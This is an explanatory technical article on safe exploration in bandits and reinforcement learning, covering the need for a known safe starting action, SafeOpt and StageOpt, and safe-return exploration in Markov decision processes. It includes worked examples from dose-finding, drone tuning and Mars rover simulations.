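# Safe bandits and reinforcement learning from a known safe set: how the methods work and what they must be told in advance

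## Why the first choice is the hard one when every choice must be safe

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, called the learner, can learn by trial and error when some trials would do harm. The learner picks actions one after another and uses the results to improve, but it must satisfy a safety condition while it is still finding out which actions violate that condition. Researchers study this problem in bandits and reinforcement learning. Since about 2015, their main approach has been to tell the learner at least one safe action in advance and let it find others starting from there.

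### A clinic choosing doses

A clinic has a new drug in ten strengths and treats one patient after another. For each patient, it picks a dose, then records whether the drug helped and whether it caused a serious side effect. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of K actions, or arms, with unknown average results and learns about an arm only by choosing it. The benefit is the reward and the side effect is the cost. The chance that dose a helps is r(a), the chance that it harms is c(a), and the highest chance of harm the clinic accepts is the threshold τ. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) models early human trials in much this way, usually with three to ten doses and a target toxicity between 0.2 and 0.35. In this example, K = 10 and τ = 0.3.

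The usual measure of success over T patients is regret:

Regret = Σₜ [r(a\*) − r(aₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where aₜ is the dose for patient t and a\* is the most effective dose among those with c(a) ≤ τ. A stronger dose that works better but harms too often does not enter the comparison. The clinic is learning if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero. Giving everyone the weakest dose forever may be perfectly safe, but if a better safe dose exists, the regret then grows in proportion to T.

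A bandit model ignores the fact that today's choice may change tomorrow's situation, which matters in medicine. If the same patient comes back every week, the clinic needs a Markov decision process, which adds states (the patient's condition) and transition probabilities (how likely each action is to move the patient from one state to another). A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning is the search for a good policy when the learner does not know the transition probabilities.

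### Every patient, or patients on average

A stage-wise constraint applies to each choice separately:

c(aₜ) ≤ τ for every t = 1, …, T.

A cumulative constraint applies to the running total, or equivalently to the average:

(1/T) · Σₜ c(aₜ) ≤ τ.

Suppose one dose harms 10% of patients and another harms 50%. A clinic that alternates between them has an average harm rate of 30%, which meets a cumulative limit of 30% but breaks the same limit applied stage-wise with every second patient. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, describe cumulative constraints as history-dependent, since what the learner may do now depends on what it did before. A stage-wise constraint applies to each choice separately, so earlier safe choices don't make a later unsafe one acceptable.

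Whether safety is required on average or at every stage affects how an algorithm can begin. In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) require only that the average toxicity of a trial stay under the threshold with high probability. Their algorithm starts by giving each of the K doses once, including the toxic ones. They prove that, for a fixed failure probability, the expected number of patients given unsafe doses stays below a bound that does not grow with the size of the trial. This is a good result for an average constraint. But a stage-wise constraint requires every dose to be safe, so trying all K doses at the start is enough to rule the method out. The patients given unsafe doses are also largely the early ones.

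Reinforcement learning has the same split. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of the most popular formulations bounds the expected total cost of an episode. A much stricter one requires c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξ with probability 1 at every step h, where sₕ is the state, aₕ the action, c the cost and ξ the threshold. Constraints also differ in which policies they cover. If a constraint covers only the finished policy, the learner may have any number of accidents in training. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general on this basis, since safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe too.

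The stage-wise constraint above limits only the chance of harm, so a dose with c(a) = 0.1 counts as safe even though it harms one patient in ten. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead limits the realised cost, the one that actually occurs, so the size of the random fluctuations matters as well as the mean.

### Judging a dose by its best and its worst case

Once the clinic has treated some patients, their data rule out some values of c(a) at a stated probability. The remaining values form the confidence set, which for a single dose is an interval around the observed average. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses a standard margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) after n trials, so the interval misses the true value on each side with probability at most δ.

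Suppose 15 of the first 100 patients on a dose had serious side effects. With δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.245, so the interval runs from 0 (a probability cannot be negative) to 0.395. If the rate is still 15% after 400 patients, the margin halves and the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.27.

An optimistic rule permits the dose if the low end of the interval is within the limit of 0.3, while a pessimistic rule requires the high end to be within it. After 100 patients the high end is 0.395, so only the optimistic rule permits the dose. After 400 patients both do. Ordinary bandit algorithms are optimistic, in that they try whatever might still turn out to be best. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that this assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, which is false when a single mistake is irreparable.

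Methods for stage-wise constraints generally need both attitudes. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, define two sets of actions in each round. Write Cₜ for the set of cost functions still compatible with the data. Then, in the notation of the clinic,

Oₜ = {a : c(a) ≤ τ for at least one c in Cₜ},

Pₜ = {a : c(a) ≤ τ for every c in Cₜ}.

As long as Cₜ contains the true cost function, the optimistic set Oₜ includes every safe dose but may also include unsafe ones, while the pessimistic set Pₜ includes only safe doses but may miss some. Sridharan and Yoo show that, for cost functions of limited complexity, a learner can choose from Oₜ and keep its total violations growing more slowly than T. That is enough if only the long-run total matters, but a learner that must be safe in every round has to choose from Pₜ.

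The clinic got the interval in the example by giving the dose a hundred times. For a dose that nobody has taken yet, the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1, so a clinic that assumes the worst value in the interval must reject the dose.

### The first round

Before the first patient arrives, the clinic has no data, only the set of environments it considers possible. An environment is a full description of how each dose behaves. Let Safe(e) be the set of doses that are safe in environment e.

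Any rule for choosing the first patient's dose assigns a probability p(a) to each dose a. These probabilities are the same in every environment because the clinic has not yet observed anything that could distinguish one environment from another. In environment e, the probability that the rule breaks the constraint is the sum of p(a) over the doses outside Safe(e). This sum is zero in every environment only if every dose with a positive p(a) belongs to Safe(e) for every e. So a rule that is certain to be safe in round one exists if and only if at least one dose is safe in every environment the clinic considers possible, that is, if and only if P₁ is not empty.

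Most papers state this argument in a sentence. Sridharan and Yoo write that learning is impossible without an initial set of actions that is safe under every constraint function in the class. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) remark that without one they would not know where to start.

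Without a known safe option, the first choice can carry an unavoidable risk. Suppose the clinic has ten unrelated drugs, each at a single dose, instead of ten strengths of one drug, and knows that exactly one is unsafe but not which. Let pᵢ be the probability that a rule chooses drug i first. This is also the probability that its first choice violates the constraint in environment i, where drug i is the unsafe one. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/10 or more. Every rule therefore has at least a 10% chance of a violation in its worst environment, and choosing a drug uniformly at random achieves this minimum. A deterministic rule that always starts with drug 4, by contrast, is certain to violate the constraint if drug 4 is the unsafe one.

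Suppose that exactly one of the ten arms is safe. In environment i, where the safe arm is arm i, the learner picks it first with probability pᵢ and violates the constraint with probability 1 − pᵢ. These ten violation probabilities add up to 9, so at least one of them is 9/10 or more. In general, if m of K arms are unsafe and they could be any m, the worst-case probability of a violation is at least m/K. Later rounds cannot lower this probability, because the constraint covers the whole run, including the first round.

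With two arms, the bound is 1/2. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, which it calls "Heaven or Hell": one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. The paper groups the known solutions into three types: assume that the learner can recover from any error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. A safe starting point is a form of prior knowledge.

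Most theorems require safety only with high probability. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) calls an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm it pulls is safe. In round one, the sum of p(a) over the doses outside Safe(e) can therefore be as large as δ in every environment e. With finitely many doses and environments, the minimax theorem implies that such a p exists exactly when, for every probability distribution over the environments, some dose has a probability of at most δ of being unsafe. A δ of 0.05 is too small if one of ten drugs is bad and the learner doesn't know which, but it is enough if one of a hundred is bad, since a uniformly random choice is then unsafe only 1% of the time. The allowance therefore helps a learner only if nearly all the options are safe anyway. Here δ covers the risk of picking an unsafe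 dose at random, whereas in the rest of the theory it mainly covers the chance that unlucky data leave the true cost outside the confidence set.

In reinforcement learning, the same difficulty lasts beyond the first step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) points out that an agent with no prior knowledge and a random initial policy cannot guarantee that it will satisfy the constraint in every state early in training. Penalising unsafe states in the reward does not help, because the agent has to enter them often enough for the penalty to affect its behaviour.

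No real clinic thinks every drug could be the bad one, but any reason for ruling out an environment is itself prior knowledge. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm explicitly treats a known safe set as a way of ruling out environments. It takes the initial safe set as an input and begins by discarding every constraint function under which some action in that set would be unsafe.

### What a learner may be told

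Authors often assume three distinct things together: a safe starting point, a rule that links actions, and some slack at the starting point.

A starting point already known to be safe solves the first-round problem. Drug developers choose theirs using animal data. As the review *Beyond Body Weight* describes, they take the highest dose with no observed adverse effect in an animal species, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide by a safety factor, typically ten. In the trial that *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* reports, the rat dose was 50 mg per kg of body weight a day, which converts to 8.1 mg/kg in humans. A tenth of that is about 0.8 mg/kg, or roughly 50 mg for a person of 60 kg. Doses chosen from animal data can still be unsafe. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* examined past cancer-drug trials and found that an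 alternative rule based on the same kind of data would have given a safe starting dose in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, the starting dose would have exceeded the maximum tolerated dose or the dose later recommended for phase II trials, so a theorem that assumes a safe start would not apply.

The linking rule lets the result of one action count as evidence about another. If the arms are unrelated, results from a thousand patients on the safe drug give no information about the next drug. Even assuming that toxicity rises with dose is not enough, because that only shows that doses below a safe one are also safe. Wang and colleagues, in the more general of their two models, assume that toxicity increases with dose and is 1-Lipschitz, which means that raising the dose by x units raises the toxicity by at most x. If the starting dose is known to have a toxicity of 0.1 and τ is 0.3, every dose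 up to 0.2 units higher is known to be safe before anyone has tried it.

That step of 0.2 is the slack. Pacchiano and colleagues call it the safety gap, τ − c₀, where c₀ is the cost of the known safe action. If the starting dose had been exactly at 0.3, the learner could not have certified any stronger dose with the same rule. In a starker example from Sridharan and Yoo, actions are vectors a, the constraint is f·a ≤ 0 for an unknown vector f of length at most 1, and the known safe action is a = 0. Since f·0 = 0 whatever f is, playing the safe action reveals nothing about f, and the learner stays there forever. If the constraint is instead f·a ≤ b with b > 0, every action of length up to b is safe from the outset, so the learner can probe in every direction.

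The learner does not always need to know the size of the gap. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* proposes that a learner with a safe action of unknown cost repeat that action until its estimate of the cost is clearly below τ. The estimate's margin of error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many rounds to detect.

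Sometimes a single fact about the problem's structure provides both a safe first action and its slack. In *Safety by Design*, the zero action has a constraint value of zero and the threshold τ is positive, so doing nothing is always safe, with a slack of τ.

### What "unknown constraint" can mean

In most of this work, the cost function is unknown, the threshold is known, and the learner gets a noisy reading of the cost after each action. The clinic, for example, knows that it accepts a 30% risk of illness and sees which patients fall ill.

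The threshold itself may be unknown. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies Markov decision processes with unknown thresholds and says that, to its authors' knowledge, all earlier work had fixed the thresholds in advance. The first-round argument stays the same, except that each possible environment now includes a threshold as well as a cost function. A starting action must be safe under every possible combination of the two.

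The learner may also never observe safety directly. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), it sees only a noisy loss that depends on an unknown vector μ. The safety condition depends on the same μ through a matrix the learner knows, so the learner can infer safety from losses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner lacks even this indirect signal and gets feedback only when it asks a mentor. A learner with neither a signal nor a mentor can never expand its pessimistic set beyond what it was in round one.

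## Growing a safe set from a known seed, 2015 to 2018

A learner that gets a noisy reading after each action can enlarge its pessimistic set, provided it knows how the result of one action bears on the others. Sui and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this, SafeOpt, in 2015. It begins with a seed set of actions the learner knows in advance to be safe. In every round it chooses only among actions it has already certified as safe, and it uses the results to certify more.

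SafeOpt works with a finite set D of actions and an unknown function f. The learner chooses an action x and observes f(x) plus noise. The action is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a known threshold, so low values are dangerous, unlike the costs in the clinic example. The same function measures both how good an action is and whether it is safe. The learner aims to find a very good action by the end of the run while trying only safe ones, and the reward it collects along the way doesn't matter.

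### Linking one action to another

SafeOpt uses two linking rules. One is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and it usually falls as the points move apart. With a prior mean of zero, the learner's prediction for x after t readings has this mean and variance:

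μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ lists the readings, σ² is the noise variance, Kₜ holds the kernel values between the points sampled so far, and kₜ(x) holds the kernel values between x and those points.

Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the learner has a single reading of 2. At a point whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the value at the sampled point, the predicted mean is about 1.78 and the standard deviation about 0.44. The interval of plus or minus two standard deviations runs from about 0.9 to 2.7. At a point with a correlation of only 0.5, it runs from about −0.7 to 2.7. If h = 0, a pessimistic learner may try the first point but not the second. Before the reading, every interval ran from −2 to 2, so the learner could not have certified any point as safe from the Gaussian process alone.

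The other rule is the Lipschitz condition from the dose example, with a known constant L in place of 1: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all actions x and x′, where d(x, x′) is the distance between them.

### One round of SafeOpt

At the start of round t, the learner computes an interval for each action:

Qₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x),

where βₜ controls how cautious it is. It then intersects this interval with all the earlier ones for the same action, so the lower end ℓₜ(x) never falls and the upper end uₜ(x) never rises. For a seed, the first interval starts at h, because the learner already knows that the value is at least that high.

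Next it updates the certified set:

Sₜ = {x′ in D : ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x in Sₜ₋₁}.

An action x′ enters Sₜ only if its value would be high enough even in the worst case, where f is as low as possible at x and drops as steeply as L allows between x and x′.

The learner looks for two kinds of action within Sₜ. The maximisers, Mₜ, could still be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in Sₜ. The expanders, Gₜ, could help certify new actions as safe. An action x in Sₜ is an expander if uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside Sₜ. The safety test is the same except that it uses the lower end of the interval, because the learner must be pessimistic about which actions are safe to try but can be optimistic about which might be useful.

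It then samples the action with the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders. Suppose four actions A, B, C and D lie in a row, one unit apart, with h = 0 and L = 1:

| Action | Interval | Width | Certified | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 to 0.9 | 1.8 | yes | no | no |
| B | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | unknown | – | no | – | – |

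A and C are safe because B is worth at least 1.0 and each lies one unit away from it. The learner is most uncertain about A, but A cannot beat B, and even the best possible reading at A would not show that D is safe. SafeOpt therefore samples C. If further readings raise the lower bound on C to 1.0, D becomes available.

The learner can stop when every maximiser and expander has an interval narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. It then recommends the certified action whose interval has the highest lower end.

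### How far a seed reaches

Even a perfect learner with these linking rules may never be able to certify some safe actions. To describe the limit, Sui and colleagues define a one-step reachability operator. If the learner can measure values to within ε, then from a set S it can certify

Rε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ in S}.

Applying the operator repeatedly to the seed set S₀ until it adds no new actions gives the reachable set R̄ε(S₀). SafeOpt's target is the highest value in this set, which may be much lower than the highest value among all safe actions.

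A small example without noise shows how much can be lost. Take eight points on a line, with h = 0, L = 1 and these values:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

All eight points are safe, and the values at neighbouring points differ by at most 1, so L = 1 is correct. The learner starts with point 0 as its seed. The value of 2.5 there certifies points 1 and 2, and the value of 2 at point 1 certifies point 3. The value at point 3 is only 0.8, so the learner can conclude only that f(4) ≥ −0.2, and the other three points give even weaker bounds. Expansion ends with points 0 to 3. The learner recommends point 0, the seed, and never finds point 7, where the value is 3.4.

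The learner is right to stop, since a value of −0.2 at point 4 would be consistent with all its observations and the assumptions about f. A learner that starts at 7 instead certifies 4, 5 and 6 at once but never certifies point 3. Two learners with the same function and constants can therefore end up with certified sets that share no points, purely because they started in different places.

SafeOpt also cannot reach a safe region disconnected from its seed, as Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe*. In the eight-point example, the safe region is connected, but the learner still can't cross it because the values in the middle are too close to the safety threshold.

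The reach also depends on L. If the learner uses L = 2, which is valid but too cautious, it can certify only points 0 to 2 from a seed at 0 and only points 5 to 7 from a seed at 7. If it uses L = 0.5, it immediately certifies everything up to point 5 from the seed at 0. That does no harm on this function, but on one with f(4) = −0.2 the learner could go straight to an unsafe point. Noise also shortens the reach. With L = 1 and values known only to within 0.6, a learner starting at 0 can no longer certify point 3.

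### The guarantee

The theorem for SafeOpt assumes that every seed is safe, that f is L-Lipschitz and that the noise is bounded. It also assumes ‖f‖² ≤ B, where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel generates. A function that is large or varies sharply relative to the kernel has a large norm. The learner must know B, because it sets the caution parameter to

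βₜ = 2B + 300 · γₜ · log³(t/δ),

where γₜ is the largest amount of information that t readings can give about f. Let t\* be the first round for which

t\* / (βγ) ≥ C₁ · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

with β and γ at their values for round t\* and C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

- f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t ≥ 1;
- from round t\* on, the value of the recommended action is within ε of the highest value in R̄ε(S₀).

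Safety holds from the first round and doesn't depend on t\*. Near-optimality is relative only to the reachable set, so in the eight-point example a learner that starts at 0 and settles on 2.5 meets the theorem's guarantee.

The proof divides the run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, the intervals of the maximisers and expanders keep shrinking. Once every expander has an interval narrower than ε, either the next reading enlarges the certified set or that set already contains all of R̄ε(S₀). Each enlargement adds at least one action, so the bound on the number of rounds grows with the size of the reachable set. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side of the condition, and since β and γ also grow with time, t\* grows at least fourfold.

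The proof needs extremely wide intervals. With B = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, √β is about 1,150 in round 100, compared with 2 in the earlier example. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior variance is 1, and the learner chose the same action in all 99 earlier rounds. Its interval for that action would still extend more than 11 units to either side. But with this prior, ‖f‖² ≤ 1 already implies that f stays between −1 and 1, so the interval adds nothing. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proven factor with an unproven one, usually a constant such as 2. They also write that engineers cannot derive a norm bound from what engineers usually know.

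### Random functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm for Gaussian processes, always picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + √β · σ, with no safety restriction, so comparing SafeOpt with it tests the effect of that restriction. SAFE-UCB follows the same rule but picks only from the certified set, which it builds as SafeOpt does. Comparing SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB therefore tests the value of deliberately sampling expanders.

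The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 by 50 grid, with L estimated from the slopes of several sampled functions. Each algorithm ran on each function from 100 random safe seeds, for 100 rounds per run. Regret was the gap between the highest value in the reachable set and the best value found so far. On average, SafeOpt had lower regret than SAFE-UCB. SAFE-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because its selection rule did not favor poor actions at the edge of the certified set, even where sampling one would have let it certify better ones. GP-UCB reached negative regret because it could find high values outside the reachable set, but it took a number of unsafe samples to do so. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely sampled below the threshold.

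This test used functions that matched the learner's assumptions by construction. The second test used real film ratings from the MovieLens-100k dataset, which covers 1,682 films and 943 users. The researchers used a subset of the users to build 20 numerical features for each film and a prior over tastes. The learner then recommended films to a new user one at a time, choosing from those the user had rated, and received the actual rating after each choice. A film was safe if its rating was at least the mean of all ratings.

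One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated five out of five. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. When the researchers ended each run at the first unsafe recommendation, GP-UCB broke the constraint considerably sooner than SafeOpt or SAFE-UCB. When the runs continued for the full 300 rounds, GP-UCB explored nearly the whole reachable set, but its average rating was lower. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB, and both still made occasional unsafe recommendations. All three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, so SafeOpt's only advantage over GP-UCB in this test was safety.

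The third test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the animals' spinal cords through implanted electrodes and measured the activity in their leg muscles. Four coordinates describe the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration, and a configuration counts as safe if the muscle response exceeds a threshold. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations. GP-UCB again soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set and had higher average responses. The fitted kernel already captured much of how the configurations relate to one another, and a clinic treating its first patient would have to get that information from somewhere else.

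The paper also describes a variant that certifies an action if either the Lipschitz bound or the action's own interval lies above h. The size of D then replaces the size of the reachable set in the theorem, which makes the bound worse, but the algorithm expands the safe set less conservatively and depends less on the choice of L. In practice, the learner can drop L and rely on the intervals alone.

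### Tuning a quadrotor

The version without L became the usual one in robotics. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used it to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor helicopter. An action was a pair of controller gains, which set how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from a target and to its own speed. Each round was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre sideways. The performance score penalised tracking errors and control effort. A flight counted as safe if its score was above a threshold, because an unstable controller was expected to score badly.

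Without L, the learner checks each candidate by adding an imaginary reading at the upper end of the candidate's interval and recomputing the Gaussian process. The candidate is an expander if any new action would then pass the safety test.

The search covered 10,000 pairs of gains and deliberately included some that were certain to crash the drone. The starting gains flew poorly but stably. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun at the corner of the grid farthest from the gains already tested, where the controller is unstable. SafeOpt took its first few samples close to the starting gains and then spread out, and it found a controller with a fast, smooth response. None of its 30 flights fell below the threshold, but 30 flights are weak evidence about rare failures. If each flight had an independent 5% chance of violating the constraint, about one in five 30-flight runs would still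 show no violation.

The method needs slack here too, so the threshold must be below the starting controller's score, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note. The engineers must therefore accept flights somewhat worse than the one that controller already produces.

A single score is a crude measure of safety, since a drone can track its target well and still pass too close to an obstacle. The later version separates the two. Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning*, state the problem as

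maximise J(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q,

where θ stands for the controller parameters, J is performance and each gᵢ is a separate safety function. The learner measures J and all the gᵢ in every experiment and models each with a Gaussian process. Baumann and colleagues define gᵢ as the lowest value that a safety quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, takes during the whole experiment. The condition gᵢ ≥ 0 then covers every moment of it.

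An action enters the certified set only if it passes the test for all q constraints. With Lipschitz constants, the learner may use different neighbours for different constraints. For example, one earlier flight may show that a new setting keeps the aircraft far enough from the wall, and another that it keeps the aircraft within the speed limit. Baumann and colleagues therefore count an action as an expander if a good reading there could certify a new action on even one constraint. The seed must satisfy all the constraints, so adding constraints can only make a seed harder to find.

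According to its documentation, the SafeOpt software follows the same design. The user supplies a list of Gaussian processes, the first for performance and the others for safety, each with its own threshold. By default the program uses no Lipschitz constant and sets β to 2. It also rescales the uncertainties, because the sampling rule picks the widest interval, and widths in metres and degrees can't be compared directly.

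Computation limits the method to a few parameters. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 points for two parameters and 100 million for four. Duivenvoorden and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed grid with a particle swarm, a set of candidate points that move through the parameter space to find promising settings. The swarm is a heuristic and may miss the best candidate, but the learner still applies the safety test to each setting before using it in flight.

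In all these experiments, each flight starts afresh, so the choice of gains in one flight does not restrict the next. SafeMDP, from 2016, applies the same idea to problems where one choice does restrict the next. The methods also assume that f stays the same. *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters*, by Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, drops this assumption. When the readings depart too far from the model, the algorithm returns to a safe backup controller and starts exploring again.

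### Expanding first, optimising later

SafeOpt compares interval widths in each round to choose between expansion and optimisation. This comparison is awkward when there are several functions on different scales, even after rescaling. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) avoid the comparison in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* with StageOpt, an algorithm that splits the run into two stages. During the first T₀ rounds, the learner samples the expander with the widest interval for any of the safety functions. For the remaining rounds, it runs GP-UCB on the performance function inside the certified set.

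The split also lets the two stages use different kinds of feedback. A doctor could first ask a patient only whether each stimulation is comfortable, and measure its benefit later. In the second stage, the learner could even learn from the patient saying which of two treatments was better.

StageOpt comes with one theorem for each stage. The theorem on expansion has the same form as SafeOpt's, with a number of rounds that grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε². For the second stage, the learner comes within ζ of the best value in the certified set after Y rounds, where Y is the smallest number that satisfies

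(4√2/√Y) · (B√γ + σ√(2γ(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ,

with γ at its value for Y readings. The size of the certified set does not appear in this condition. What remains is the usual cost of optimising a function with a Gaussian process, so the extra price of safety falls on the first stage.

The intervals are also much narrower than in 2015, because the proof uses a later result by Chowdhury and Gopalan. The learner now takes μ ± βσ with

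βₜ = B + σ√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

With the same values as before (B = 1, γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and noise of 0.1), the interval extends about 1.5 standard deviations to each side instead of 1,150. A learner could use an interval this narrow if it knew B.

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on random functions on a 25 by 25 grid, with either one or three safety functions. They drew 30 combinations of performance and safety functions and, for each combination, ran 100 rounds from each of 10 random seeds. StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found good actions sooner, though the two performed about equally well in the simplest setting, with one safety function. Every seed had to lie at least half a standard deviation above the safety threshold, so the results don't show what happens when a seed barely meets it.

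They also used the version based on comparisons to treat a patient with paralysis in all four limbs, running 564 trials of spinal stimulation over ten weeks to try to restore the patient's grip. The algorithm chose patterns for an implant with 32 electrodes, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm sampled no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns did better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

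The experiment had one patient and no control, and the physicians themselves judged when the safe region was complete. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that the model assumes the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same over the ten weeks. If the patient's grip improved with practice, some of the late gain would have come from the training rather than the choice of patterns.

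## Safe states and safe starting policies in reinforcement learning, 2012 to 2019

SafeOpt can try any certified action in any round, but a rover on rough ground can test a spot only by driving there, and it may then be unable to drive out. At the bottom of a steep crater, it can be upright and undamaged and still have no safe move left. A learner in a Markov decision process therefore has to check both that a state is safe and that it has a safe way out.

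### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety solely as the learner's ability to get back from the states it visits. Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed that the environment was ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, every mistake is reversible, and the learner can explore by going wherever it has been least often. The assumption fails for most physical machines. For example, a model helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to where it was.

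Their definition uses a home state s₀ and a random time T at which someone recalls the agent. An exploration policy π is safe at level δ if there is a return policy ρ such that an agent that follows π until time T and ρ afterwards satisfies

Pr(the agent gets back to s₀) ≥ δ.

A higher δ means more safety here, whereas in the SafeOpt theorems δ is the probability of failure. This method's probability of safety accounts for both chance events and the agent's ignorance of the dynamics. The agent must therefore start with a prior belief, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. This belief must link different transitions, because otherwise the agent could learn about a slope only by driving onto it. In the experiments, the belief is about the heights of squares on a map. Each height affects several transitions, and the agent can see the heights of nearby squares without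 driving onto them.

The same return policy has to work across the environments that the agent considers possible. Suppose two bridges lead home, and the agent knows that exactly one will collapse but not which. A way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Averaging over the possible environments can also hide a danger. Suppose a rover can drop off a ledge, and there is a 20% chance that the ledge is too high to climb back up. If it is too high, every attempt to climb it will fail, so the true probability of return is 0.8. But in the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the others, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get back.

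Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. Their algorithm plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. If a move either always works, with probability p, or never works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For the ledge, where p = 0.8, this is 0.32. The rover needs an expected 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts in the average model, so the algorithm estimates its return probability as 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. The estimated risk is therefore 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. This error is conservative, but it makes the agent rule out some trips that meet the required safety level.

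They tested the method in simulation on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The prior belief came from satellite data. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the height map's entropy, a measure of its remaining uncertainty, in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
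|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The explorer with no safety constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that used the average model without the penalty did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. At level 1, safe exploration was impossible. The algorithm plans again after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the 0.98 level applies to each plan separately and gives a weaker guarantee over all 15,000 steps.

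### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and returnable

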